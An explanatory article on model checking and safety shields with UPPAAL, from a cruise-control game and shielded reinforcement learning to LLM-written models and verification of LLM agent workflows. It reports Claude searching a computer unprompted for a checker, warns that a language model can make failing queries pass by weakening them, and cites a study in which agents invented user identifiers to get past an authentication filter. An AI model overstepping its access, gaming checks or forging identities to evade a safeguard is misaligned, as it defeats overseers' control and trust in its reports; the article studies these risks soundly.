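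The game uses whole numbers, which is harmless here. Each second, it adds the average of the old and new relative speeds to the distance. Accelerations are even numbers, so this average is always whole and the distance is exact at the end of every second. Within a second, the real distance can dip up to half a metre below its values at the start and end. This happens, for example, when Ego brakes while Front speeds up, and the cars go from approaching at 2 metres per second to separating at 2 metres per second. The strategy keeps the distance at 6 metres or more at whole seconds, so the real distance never falls below 5.5 metres.

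### A braking case by hand

Suppose Ego drives at 14 metres per second, Front drives at 10, and the gap is 50 metres. Ego brakes now, and Front brakes as hard as the model allows.

Both cars lose 2 metres per second every second, so Ego keeps approaching at 4 metres per second. After 10 seconds, Front is reversing at its limit of 10 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by 40 metres. Ego needs another 2 seconds to reach the same reversing speed, and the gap shrinks by 4 more metres in that time. The cars end up 6 metres apart, so Ego has kept the minimum distance. If the gap had started at 49 metres, it would have shrunk to exactly 5, which breaks the requirement.

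If Ego is the faster car, with speed vₑ, and Front has speed v_f, the gap shrinks during braking by

[(vₑ + 10)² − (v_f + 10)²] / 4.

Front's hardest braking is always its most dangerous answer, because it puts Front as far back as possible at every moment. The formula therefore shows which of Ego's choices are safe. For the same speeds, 14 and 10, they are:

| Ego's choice for the next second | Speeds after it, if Front brakes | Gap lost in that second | Gap lost later, if both brake | Smallest safe gap |
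|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 12 and 8 | 4 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| keep speed | 14 and 8 | 5 m | 63 m | 74 m |
| accelerate | 16 and 8 | 6 m | 88 m | 100 m |

At a gap of 80 metres, Ego may brake or keep its speed but may not accelerate. Below 50 metres, none of the three choices is safe against every response by the car ahead, so a winning strategy keeps Ego out of such states.

When Front is already reversing at full speed, the formula reduces to the square of the closing speed divided by four. This agrees with the smallest safe distances computed at Aalborg University for each relative speed, which follow a quadratic curve when the cars are approaching each other.

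Much of the required gap exists because Front may reverse. If both cars could only brake to a standstill, Ego would need 49 metres to stop and Front 25, so an initial gap of 30 metres would be enough instead of 50. Reversing also increases the sensor range Ego needs. If Ego drives at 20 metres per second and meets a car reversing at 10, it must start braking more than 230 metres away, so either the sensor has to reach that far or the model has to exclude such a meeting.

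### Learning to follow closely

The safe strategy allows Ego to stay at home or to drive backwards forever. To get a useful car, Larsen and his colleagues had UPPAAL STRATEGO choose among the safe moves by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually prefers those that bring lower costs or higher rewards. The cost D was the distance between the cars, added up over 100 seconds:

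`strategy safeFast = minE (D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe`

The words `under safe` restrict the learner to moves that the safe strategy allows. During learning, the distance follows differential equations and Front chooses its moves at random.

| | Random choice among safe moves | Learned choice among safe moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 138 | 24 |
| Front's speed minus Ego's, in simulated runs | −22 to 30 | −4 to 4 |

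An average of 24 metres leaves little room for improvement. By the formula above, keeping a constant speed behind an equally fast car requires a gap of 36 metres at 20 metres per second, 26 metres at 10, and 16 metres at a standstill.

Solving the game guarantees that the learned strategy is safe for every behaviour of Front in the model, including behaviour that never came up in training. The short average distance comes from training against a random Front, so a driver with other habits could make Ego fall further behind without making it unsafe.

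### Shields for learned controllers

A shield is a strategy of this kind used as a filter for a learned controller. In every state, it allows only actions from the computed safe set. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works inside, so the controller can be a neural network too large to check exhaustively.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of using a shield. A pre-shield is active during training, so the learner chooses only among safe actions. A post-shield is added after training and replaces unsafe actions while the controller is in use. The researchers tested both on five systems, including the cruise control problem, a voltage converter and an oil pump. For comparison, they also trained agents without a shield that received a penalty for each safety violation. Larger penalties made these agents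 safer but did not guarantee safety.

When a post-shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may remain. Brorholt and colleagues tried four ways of choosing among them in the cruise control problem, where the aim is to follow the other car as closely as possible:

| Shield | How the replacement is chosen | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| post-shield | at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
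| post-shield | to keep interventions rare | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| post-shield | to keep the cost low | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| post-shield | by the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| pre-shield | no replacement needed | 6,912 | – |

The pre-shielded agent's cost was 39 per cent lower than the first post-shielded agent's. An agent that trains without a shield may learn to rely on manoeuvres that the shield later forbids, leaving it in situations for which it has learned no good response.

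### A shield built from samples

The 2015 game could use exact whole-number arithmetic, but most physical systems don't allow this. Brorholt and colleagues therefore divided the continuous states into small cells and solved the game on the cells. They needed to know which cells the system can reach from each cell under each action, a question that is also undecidable for nonlinear systems.

The method uses simulation to approximate which cells can be reached from each cell. It starts runs at evenly spaced points in the cell, such as four values per variable, and records where they end. Simulation can miss a reachable cell if only an untested point leads there. The game then omits a possible move by the environment, so the shield may allow an action that leads to a crash. Because simulation under-approximates the reachable cells, the shield's guarantee is only statistical.

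Building a shield with about 1.5 million cells for the cruise control problem took 13 to 36 minutes. The researchers then tested the shields with an agent that picked its actions at random, because a well-trained agent might seldom challenge them. They found no unsafe run and calculated, with 99 per cent confidence, that at least 99.9995 per cent of runs are safe. This result still allows for a rate of up to five crashes per million runs, and it applies only to the random behaviour of the simulated car ahead.

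An exact alternative is much slower. JuliaReach, a program that over-approximates the reachable states of hybrid systems, took 41 hours to produce a shield for a game in which a player must keep a ball bouncing. The sampling method took 19 minutes on the same grid.

The voltage converter results show that sampling can miss transitions that change the outcome. With two sample points per variable on a coarse grid, the method produced a shield that passed the statistical test. With three or four points on the same grid, it found more transitions, and in the resulting game no strategy was safe from the initial state. The first shield may be safe in practice, but it was computed from a game that left out possible moves of the environment.

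All states in a cell share the same permitted actions, so one dangerous state in a large cell can rule out actions that are safe almost everywhere else in it. With cells twice as wide in every dimension, the cruise control problem had only about 190,000 cells, and the method found no safe strategy from the initial state. Halving the cell width in every dimension doubles the number of cells once for each variable.

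UPPAAL can now build such shields automatically. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a UPPAAL model, a safety query and a grid, then simulates and solves the game. The tool also merges neighbouring cells that have the same permitted actions, which makes the shield small enough for an embedded computer. For the bouncing ball, building the shield took 218 seconds, and merging reduced it from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions.

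The ball example also shows why a learning agent needs the shield. Each hit carries a penalty, and an agent that learned only to keep the penalty low never hit the ball, so all 10,000 test runs ended with the ball on the ground. With the shield, the agent hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed.

The tool's guarantee is again statistical. Brorholt and colleagues state that their shields are at least 99.47 per cent safe with 99 per cent confidence, but 10,000 runs without a failure give a lower limit of 99.947 per cent. That limit matches their figure for the ball, a failure probability of at most 0.00053, so 99.47 is probably a misprint. They also warn that users can make a shield unsound by leaving a variable out of the grid, because the tool then gives that variable its initial value in every simulation.

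### A shield that changes during training

All these shields require a model of the system before training begins. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a partial model, which specifies the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities. The method estimates the probabilities while the agent trains and recomputes the shield after every 1,000 training runs.

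The shield normally blocks an action if the risk of an unsafe state within the next 100 steps is more than 5 per cent. Early estimates are uncertain, so the method estimates the risk as a range. If the range is 3 to 10 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield can prevent the agent from ever learning that an action is safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5 per cent of its training steps and picks an action at random, so training is not fully safe.

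The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments and repeated every experiment 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by passing close to a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, the trained agent ended 99.2 per cent of its runs unsafely. With the adaptive shield, it ended about 4 per cent unsafely, close to the 4.5 per cent for a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the adaptive shield's caution reduced the agent's reward to 8.27, compared with 19.86 under the shield that used the true probabilities.

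The 5 per cent limit does not apply to whole runs. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, 8.3 per cent of runs were unsafe. The shield does not count risks the agent has already taken, and when every action exceeds the limit, it allows those closest to the safest one. It also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of runs became unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead. The two-car game has no fixed horizon, because its safe set contains only states from which Ego can stay safe forever.

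### More than two cars

Each additional car adds a speed and a distance to the game, so the number of states grows exponentially. The 2024 study measured this growth for a platoon in which every car except the first had a computed controller. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute one joint shield for three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the computation complete. When they reduced the largest permitted distance between cars from 200 to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes.

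Building a separate shield for each car takes much less computation, but the simplest version fails because no shield can by itself guarantee a car's distance from the car ahead. A car can't stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and a damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car ahead.

The solution is to assume, for each car, that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind has to guarantee this. The assumptions run in one direction, starting from the last car, which has no car behind it. This order rules out circular arguments, in which two cars are each safe only because the other is assumed to be.

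With these assumptions, the shields for the reduced three-car problem took 3 seconds to compute. A single shield for the full range of distances took 6.5 seconds and was reused for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. The cars don't need to communicate. The guarantee is exact for the model, but it requires every car to follow its shield, and one human driver in the middle of the platoon would break the assumption that the car ahead relies on.

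Not every group of agents can be divided this easily. Gu used both game solving and learning to plan missions for several vehicles in a quarry. Game solving finds a correct plan whenever one exists, but it does not scale to large numbers of vehicles. Learning works for more vehicles, and any plan it produces is still correct, but it may miss a plan that exists.

### A car ahead that brakes harder than the model allows

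A winning strategy is guaranteed to work only against the opponents in the model. In the cruise control game, the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, but a real car can brake at about 8 on a dry road.

Suppose that both cars drive at 20 metres per second with a gap of 36 metres, the smallest gap at which the strategy lets Ego keep its speed. Just after Ego chooses to do so, Front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after 25 metres. Ego covers 20 metres before its next decision and then needs another 100 metres to stop at its modelled braking rate. It has 41 metres left, so it hits Front at about 15 metres per second, or 55 kilometres per hour.

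A small excess would do no harm, because the gap includes room for Front to reverse. If Front only stops, the strategy keeps the minimum distance as long as Front brakes at no more than about 2.2 metres per second squared. This margin is accidental and far too small for an emergency stop.

A runtime monitor could detect that Front is braking too hard, but the safe set contains no better action than braking at 2, so Ego would need an emergency brake outside the model. If Ego also braked at 8 from its next decision onwards, it would stop 16 metres behind Front. How Ego's braking rate compares with Front's therefore matters more than either rate alone, and a loaded lorry following a sports car is in a worse position than a car following an identical one.

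The engineers can also give Front the stronger brakes in the model and solve the game again. If Ego still brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it has to stay more than 100 metres behind Front at 20 metres per second, even if Front cannot reverse. On a busy road, other drivers would move into such a gap. A slower car that cuts in 15 metres ahead of Ego puts the system outside the safe set, where the strategy offers no guarantee.

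## Models written and repaired with a language model

In the cases so far, people wrote the models by hand, except for the platoon agent's automaton, which was partly derived. UPPAAi, an extension of UPPAAL developed at Aalborg University, gives much of this work to a large language model, a program that can write prose and code after being trained on large amounts of text. The user describes a system or a problem in ordinary language, the language model proposes automata and queries, and UPPAAL checks them. Dolog and colleagues tried this in seven cases with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

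A language model can write an automaton that looks right but contains errors. UPPAAL catches some of these errors, but it cannot determine whether the automaton describes the real system or whether the query expresses what the user wants.

### The loop and its tools

Suppose a user asks why two cars in a model can collide. Claude reads the model, inserts a query and starts the checker. UPPAAL returns a verdict and, on request, a trace. Claude explains the result, proposes a repair, edits the model and runs the check again. The user sees the changes in the normal UPPAAL editor and can modify them. Under UPPAAi's rules, a claim about correctness counts only if a UPPAAL result supports it.

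The language model works through a set of functions that UPPAAL provides:

| Purpose | What the language model can do |
|---|---|
| Context | find out what the user has selected and whether the model has changed |
| Model | read or replace automata, edit single locations and edges, check the syntax |
| Declarations | read or replace clocks, variables and functions |
| Queries | list, insert and remove queries |
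| Verification | start or stop a check, set options, read verdicts, traces and plots |

A chat window inside UPPAAL limits the language model to these functions. In the seven cases, Claude ran in an external program that connects to UPPAAL and may also read files and start other programs. During one session, it searched the computer unprompted for `verifyta`, the command-line checker, and used it to check many variants of a model. This was helpful, but Dolog and colleagues warn that such broad access could leak information.

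The interface also caused problems. Replacing a whole model erased the editor's undo history, so Claude had to save the user's work first. In one session, a check kept running past its time limit and blocked all further requests.

### Two colliding cars

The lane-change case began with a faulty model in which two cars on a motorway could collide. Dolog and colleagues had repeatedly tried to fix it in spare half-hours. In a session with 12 prompts and 56 calls to UPPAAL's functions, Claude used the checker to find two bugs, which it explained and fixed.

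The model was too large for an exhaustive check, so Claude shortened the lanes from 700 units to 120. If the model stores positions as whole numbers, this cuts the possible combinations of positions for two cars about 34-fold, from 490,000 to 14,400.

But the exhaustive result covers only the short road. A car that needs 200 units to catch up with another cannot do so on a road of 120 units. To extend the result to the long road, an engineer would have to show from the cars' speeds and braking distances that every dangerous encounter there also occurs on the short one. The summary of the case gives no such argument.

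At the user's suggestion, Claude used statistical model checking to check the full model, which has more lanes and cars. The results are estimates from random runs, although Dolog and colleagues call them guarantees.

The case used reachability and statistical queries, neither of which proves that a car that wants to change lanes eventually does. In *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, Schwammberger (2018) modelled an existing lane-change controller by hand. UPPAAL confirmed that the controller was safe, but the work also showed that it could fail to make progress, and Schwammberger had to extend the controller.

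### A single instant in Fischer's protocol

In another session, a newcomer to model checking asked Claude to explain a model of Fischer's protocol for sharing a resource. The model has six processes and a shared variable `id`, which is 0 when the resource is free. Each process follows these steps:

1. When `id` is 0, the process may make a request. It sets its clock x to zero.
2. Within 2 time units, it writes its own number into `id` and sets x to zero again.
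3. It waits until x > 2. If `id` still contains its number, it uses the resource. Otherwise it has to try again later.

The protocol depends on timing. Once a process has written its number to `id`, no other process can make a new request, and those that have already made one must write within 2 time units. So after more than 2 time units, `id` no longer changes, and only the last process to write reads its own number there.

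Claude changed x > 2 to x ≥ 2, and in 0.007 seconds UPPAAL found a six-step run in which two processes use the resource together. One run of this length begins with processes 1 and 2 both making a request at time 0, and process 1 writing its number immediately. At time 2, process 1 finds its own number and starts to use the resource. Process 2 is still allowed to write at that instant, and does. At time 4, process 2 finds its own number and starts to use the resource too. Random simulation rarely produces this exact timing.

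The location in which a process prepares to write has the invariant x ≤ 2. Claude also wrongly predicted that two processes could use the resource at the same time without this invariant. UPPAAL reported that they still could not. The edge for writing has its own guard x ≤ 2, which prevents a late write. But without the invariant, nothing forces a process to write in time. UPPAAL found a deadlock after six steps, which is what happens if all six processes make a request and then miss the deadline.

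One query was meant to check that every process that requests the resource eventually gets it. It failed at first for a common reason, which is that the model let a process wait forever even when it could act. Claude changed the model so that processes have to act when they can. UPPAAL then found a 15-step run with a loop in which a process never gets its turn, which is the problem the query was meant to find.

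### Clocks as an assumption

In the network case, two devices send messages through a switch to a receiver, and each message must arrive within 48 time units. Every device has its own clock and opens its transmission gates on a fixed schedule. Claude built the model from a published paper on such networks and a structure suggested by the user, who knew other real-time protocols but not this one. The study compared three schedules.

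In one schedule, two streams of messages share a transmission window. The longest delay was 46 time units with perfect clocks, and it grew by one unit for each unit of clock deviation. A deviation of 2 brought the delay right up to the deadline. A deviation of 3 broke the deadline and could also make a message miss its window and wait for the next cycle, which raised the longest delay to 133. Another schedule, which did not keep the streams apart, missed its deadline even with perfect clocks.

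Claude predicted that, with a deviation of 3, the shared schedule would miss a deadline with a probability of 1 in 64, or about 0.016. Simulation gave an estimate between 0.027 and 0.038. A check of every combination of clock offsets then found a case that the prediction had left out, in which the switch runs late and a message takes 49 time units. The correct probability was 2 in 64, or about 0.031.

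The exhaustive check also exposed errors in the version of the model that Claude had written for simulation. Three simulation results contradicted earlier verdicts or predictions, and each time the error was in the simulation model. In one case, an edge that should have fired at random never fired. Comparing the two methods is a useful test, but it can miss an error that both models share, such as one from a misreading of the network paper.

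The limit of 2 assumes that each clock has a fixed offset, so a late clock delays all events on its device by the same amount. The looser model, which failed even with perfect clocks, times every event independently. A device in that model can send a message early and open its gate late, although both events depend on the same clock.

Real clocks also drift, so their offsets change over time. When offsets changed during the run, a deviation of 3 caused a missed deadline within ten cycles in about 14 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 3.2 per cent when offsets were fixed. This model is still simplified, because its clocks change in whole steps and every transmission takes exactly its planned time.

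In an ordinary timed automaton, all clocks advance at exactly the same rate. Anuj Puri showed in the late 1990s that a model can be safe with such clocks but unsafe if they drift apart at all. This happens because a tiny error can accumulate over many rounds.

For example, two delivery robots cross the same junction every 10 seconds, each controlled by its own timer. Crossing takes 2 seconds, and the second robot starts 5 seconds after the first. With ideal clocks, the robots are never in the junction together, and UPPAAL confirms this. If one clock runs faster than the other by one part in a million, their relative timing shifts by 10 microseconds per round. After 300,000 rounds, or about five weeks, they collide. A clock that is ten times more accurate only postpones the collision to about a year.

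Martin De Wulf and colleagues later studied models in which every guard is slightly wider than written, so that x ≤ 10 becomes x ≤ 10 + Δ. They showed that an algorithm can decide whether a model remains safe for some Δ greater than zero. An ordinary UPPAAL check does not answer this, but engineers can add a specific timing error to the model and check it again. If each robot's timer may run for anything from 9.9 to 10.1 seconds, the gap can shrink by 0.2 seconds per round, and UPPAAL finds the collision after about 15 rounds. Engineers can prevent the collision by making the robots synchronise their clocks regularly or check that the junction is free.

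### Wrong models and weak queries

Language models make it easier to produce a model that doesn't match the real system, and a proof about such a model doesn't show that the system is safe. *SysMoBench* (2025) tested how well language models describe real software systems in TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker. The language models sometimes imitated well-known TLA+ models from their training data and left out important features of the system they were describing. A checker can still confirm every query on such a model. The generated models were nevertheless useful for finding errors, because they reproduced known bugs in five systems.

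A language model may also invent the environment. In another UPPAAi case, Claude modelled a stormwater pond and used UPPAAL STRATEGO to learn when to open its outlet. Claude chose the rainfall figures, which ranged from 34 to 108 millimetres a day, while the Danish average is about 2. It told the user that these figures were for stress testing. Otherwise, the user might have taken the calculated chance of flooding as a forecast for a real pond.

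The pond example also shows why a safety query alone can be too weak. The water level was supposed to stay between 1 and 2.5 metres. In the overflow query, a controller that opened and closed the outlet at random let the pond overflow about as rarely as the learned controller did, but only because it kept the pond almost empty. The average level was 0.22 metres, compared with 1.32 under the learned controller.

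A query holds vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the result, as defined in *LASA* (2025), a study of hardware properties generated with language models. Engineers can test for this by changing part of the query and running it again. If `A[] V.ObstacleSeen imply V.Braking` still passes with `false` in place of `V.Braking`, the original result is not evidence about braking. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, note that a vacuous pass often indicates a fault in the model, its environment or the query.

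In *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts*, Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig (2026) translate descriptions written by a language model into logical formulas to check them. One of their examples is a processor that stays busy if jobs are waiting when it finishes one. The formula for this rule, "busy and jobs waiting implies busy", tests nothing. It is true whatever the model does, because the logic cannot distinguish the processor's present state from its next one. They also convert the resulting models into UPPAAL automata by hand and check that they are free of deadlocks and can reach every state. A processor that handles jobs in the wrong order could still pass these checks.

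A language model can also make a failed query pass by weakening the query or restricting the UPPAAL model. If `A[] V.Braking imply x<=3` fails because braking can take 4 time units, changing 3 to 5 makes it pass. So does adding an invariant that removes slow braking, or restricting the obstacle so that the vehicle never has to brake. The functions in UPPAAi let a language model change both the UPPAAL model and the queries, so the user has to review both.

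Sometimes a weaker query is reasonable. In one case, the user wanted to know whether a conveyor belt puts every red and black box in the right place. A query requiring that all boxes eventually be sorted failed because part of the model could remain idle. The final query required only that the boxes be sorted whenever the system is at rest. A belt that never stops would satisfy this query, so the session also included a check that the model can reach the intended final state.

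### Breaking the model on purpose

A query that fails on a deliberately broken model can detect at least the planted fault. The engineer then restores the original model and runs the query again.

In the conveyor belt example, a piston pushes each black box off the belt 75 time units after a sensor detects it. The original program had one timer. If a second black box was detected before the first reached the piston, the timer restarted and the first box went past. Claude gave each box its own timer. Since boxes are at least 10 time units apart, it argued that no more than eight can be between the sensor and the piston at once, so eight timers are enough for any number of boxes.

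UPPAAL confirmed the query for eight black boxes and eight timers. With five black boxes and only four timers, the query failed as it should, which shows that it can detect a shortage of timers. The claim that eight timers are always enough still rests on Claude's reasoning about the spacing, because UPPAAL checked it only for particular numbers of boxes.

If a query still passes on the broken model, the engineer has to find out whether the query is too weak or the change is harmless for the requirement being checked. When Claude removed the invariant from Fischer's protocol, the query about sharing the resource still passed because a guard gave the same protection. The query was not too weak, because it had failed after the change from > to ≥.

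This work can be partly automated. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) describes a tool for Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against written specifications. The tool can introduce 40 kinds of fault into a program. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 programs, examined some of the undetected faults by hand and found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code. UPPAAL's *Online Documentation* lists a plug-in, UrPal, that looks for common modelling mistakes.

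When a query fails on the broken model, the engineer should also read the trace, because something other than the planted fault may have caused the failure. In the conveyor belt case, the shortage of timers meant that a red box could be pushed off the belt too, a side effect that nobody explained.

The method also depends on choosing the right faults. A query that detects missing timers may not detect a sensor that misses a box. If one language model writes the automata, the query and the fault, all three may contain the same mistake about the system. An engineer who knows the machine should therefore choose at least some of the faults.

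### How often language models write correct models

The seven UPPAAi cases do not show how often this approach succeeds. Each was a single session with one language model, and the tool's developers judged the results. Dolog and colleagues describe their conclusions as judgements rather than measurements and plan to repeat the sessions. The lane-change repair is impressive given their earlier attempts, but they did not compare it with a full day's work by an experienced modeller.

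An independent study found much worse results, though under harder conditions. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to write 100 TLA+ models from English descriptions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ in 87 per cent of cases, but only 16 per cent of its models passed the model checker, compared with 4 per cent of GPT-5's. Across the three strongest language models, the pass rate was 25 per cent for basic tasks and 2 per cent for harder ones.

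Many tasks failed because the checker required particular names for constants and properties, and the language models often chose others. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, the best result rose from 16 to 26 per cent. The language models also had only one attempt at each task and received no feedback from the checker. In UPPAAi, Claude could read error messages and try again, and the same arrangement would probably have corrected many of the mistakes in this study. The study used language models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

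The three strongest language models produced 30 models that passed the checker, but nine of these never left the initial state. For another nine, the checker tested only that variables had values of the right type. Only the remaining 12 both left the initial state and satisfied a query about the system's behaviour.

Bisharat and colleagues report an even lower figure, with 1.7 per cent of all outputs passing meaningfully. They count a pass as meaningful only if the check fails when the property is replaced with `TRUE`. But a model that satisfies its original property should also satisfy `TRUE`, so this test does not measure whether the property was useful. They would have learned more by keeping the property and adding a fault to the model.

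Feedback from a checker helps a language model correct invalid code and failed queries, but it would not by itself have improved the 18 uninformative passes, because the checker reported no errors for them.

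## Agents driven by language models

A language model can also make the decisions in a running system. Such an agent receives a request in ordinary language, then repeatedly picks an action and reads the result until it has finished. Its actions are calls to tools, programs that look up a customer, send an email or make a payment. Kamali and colleagues could check the platoon agent's decisions because its program consists of explicit plans. A language model consists of billions of numbers instead, and no checker can search its responses to every possible prompt. But a model checker can search what the surrounding program lets the language model do.

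### The language model as an oracle

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on making LLM agents safe and describes the usual way to model them. A state records the status of the task, the agent's memory and its earlier tool calls, and a transition is an action. Labels on the states mark facts that matter for safety, such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded", and the requirements refer to these labels. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a similar model for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Its states also record which permissions each agent holds.

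Some researchers build the formal model from a plan the language model has written, so the check covers only that plan. Others define the formal model in advance and assume that the language model may choose any permitted action in any state. This over-approximation includes every choice the language model could make, even one caused by a malicious email. A safety proof therefore still applies if the developer switches to another language model, as long as the tools and permissions stay the same.

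Liveness properties are harder to prove with an oracle. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives a safety property and a liveness property for a financial agent. The safety property is that the agent never invests before another agent has calculated the risk, which ordinary program code can enforce. The liveness property is that every request eventually gets a response. An oracle that reads the same file forever violates this property. To prove it, the engineer has to add a limit, such as 50 tool calls per request, after which the program returns an error message.

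### A payment without authentication

Many developers write an agent as a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and each edge is a permitted move to another step. A step can be a call to the language model or a tool, a router that chooses between branches, or an approval by a person. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from programs written in any of four common agent frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

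Suppose a shop's agent must authenticate customers before it takes a payment. The agent's normal route is start → classify → router → authenticate → pay → end. A developer then adds a shortcut for repeat orders, router → reorder → pay.

The policy "no payment before authentication" becomes an automaton with three states: not authenticated (N), authenticated (A) and violation (V). It starts in N. From there, `authenticate` moves it to A, and `pay` moves it to V, where it stays. All other steps leave the state unchanged.

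The checker combines the graph and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs of a node and an automaton state. A breadth-first search finds these pairs:

| Steps from the start | Pairs reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | (start, N) |
| 1 | (classify, N) |
| 2 | (router, N) |
| 3 | (authenticate, A), (reorder, N) |
| 4 | (pay, A), (pay, V) |

The pair (pay, V) breaks the policy, and the search returns the path start → classify → router → reorder → pay. If the developer sends repeat orders through `authenticate`, the search reaches `pay` only in state A and the policy holds. With 7 nodes and 3 automaton states, the product has at most 21 pairs. In UPPAAL, the corresponding query would be `A[] Shop.Pay imply authenticated`.

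The search follows every edge, regardless of which one the router or language model would choose. Like other over-approximations, it can therefore produce false counterexamples. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Agentproof's policy language cannot express this example directly, so the three-state automaton has to be written by hand. The language has seven forms, such as "never use this tool" and "this tool must follow that one", but none refers to past events, and its "until" form does not allow "not". This limitation matters for the published policy on approving new software, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. Its automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment comes before an approval, so a program satisfies the rule even if it asks for approval after deploying, or deploys once and never asks.

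Many agents have no fixed route, because the language model can call any tool at any time. Each agent's graph has one node for the language model, with edges to and from every tool. The path start → language model → pay therefore breaks the policy that customers must authenticate before any payment. The policy can hold only if ordinary code enforces it by blocking unauthenticated payments, and the proof is then about that code.

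### Agentproof's results

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, some with deliberate faults. Agentproof found all the structural faults, which affected five workflows. Two of these had dead ends, including an email assistant that drafted replies to non-urgent messages but had no edge to the step that sends them. In another, agents took turns with no way to finish.

The basic check flagged ten workflows as having no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies three clear faults and six cases they considered arguable. The check is also weak because an approval step anywhere in the graph satisfies it, even on an unrelated branch. An optional check removes all approval steps and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool.

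They also checked 15 policies with the product search and with ten random runs per workflow. The search found one violation that the random runs missed, an email draft that nobody reviewed. The largest product had only 24 pairs. On artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on Agentproof as very low because it comes from a single study of workflows written by the tool's developers. The results show that Agentproof can find planted faults, but they don't show how common such faults are in real agents.

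Agentproof can also extract the graph incorrectly. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name. Xavier and colleagues point out that it misses approval steps with other names, which causes false alarms. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a workflow without any real approval would pass if it had a step called `human_readable_summary`, which the rule would count as an approval.

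### What "authenticated" leaves out

A label in the model can omit an important distinction. If a rule only requires customers to authenticate before asking for an order, a customer can authenticate as herself and then ask for a stranger's order without breaking the rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces such rules while the agent runs, and therefore also requires that the authenticated user owns the order.

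Agents can also supply false information. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safety filter blocked up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked them, they often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check. Nobody has replicated these figures. In a model with a single `authenticate` action, an invented identifier looks the same as a genuine one. To distinguish them, the modeller has to store whose identity the system has confirmed and check that `A[] Shop.Pay imply confirmed_user == owner` holds.

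Such details make the model larger. Dantas and colleagues report that existing checkers handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while tasks such as software engineering can take 50 to more than 500. If every state contains the full history, an agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10³⁰ possible histories after 30 steps. But the rule about authentication needs only one yes-or-no variable, however long the agent runs. Checking long tasks is therefore feasible for simple ordering rules, but difficult when a requirement depends on what the agent has read or written.

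### What clocks would add

No published study appears to have used UPPAAL or another checker for timed automata on an agent driven by a language model. Dantas and colleagues classify none of the 38 studies in their review under timed automata, although when they repeated their search they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed. In UPPAAi, the language model helps write the models but is not itself checked.

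Researchers have used other exhaustive tools on the systems around such agents. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines four protocols with Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. Tamarin settled 529 statements in about 100 seconds. Of these, 269 state that a particular run is possible, which guards against vacuous results. Another 101 failed, as the researchers intended, and produced counterexamples. The remaining 159 held.

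Agentproof can set a deadline only in steps. One of its policies requires an agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it, but those steps could take seconds or days. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives examples of rules that need real time, and checks them with a runtime monitor. One rule lets an agent act only if it authenticated within the last 8 hours, and another lets it operate a device at most twice in 6 hours.

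In UPPAAL, clocks would let engineers check such rules before the agent runs:

- **Expiry of permissions.** A customer's session lasts 900 seconds, and the payment service takes up to 30 seconds. If the program checks the session after 890 seconds, the payment may go through at 920. UPPAAL would find this run and confirm that the program is safe if it accepts no payment after 870 seconds. In a model without clocks, the session could expire at any moment after the check, so no safety margin would make the query pass.
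- **Timeouts.** The agent waits 10 seconds for the payment service and then sends the payment again. If the service can take 12 seconds, the customer may pay twice, which violates `A[] payments<=1`. Waiting 13 seconds solves the problem in the model, but only for a service that always answers within 12.
- **Response deadlines.** A language model has no guaranteed response time, so its location in the model has no invariant and every deadline query fails. With a timeout of 20 seconds for the language model, 10 seconds for each tool and at most 50 rounds, the customer gets a response within 1,500 seconds.

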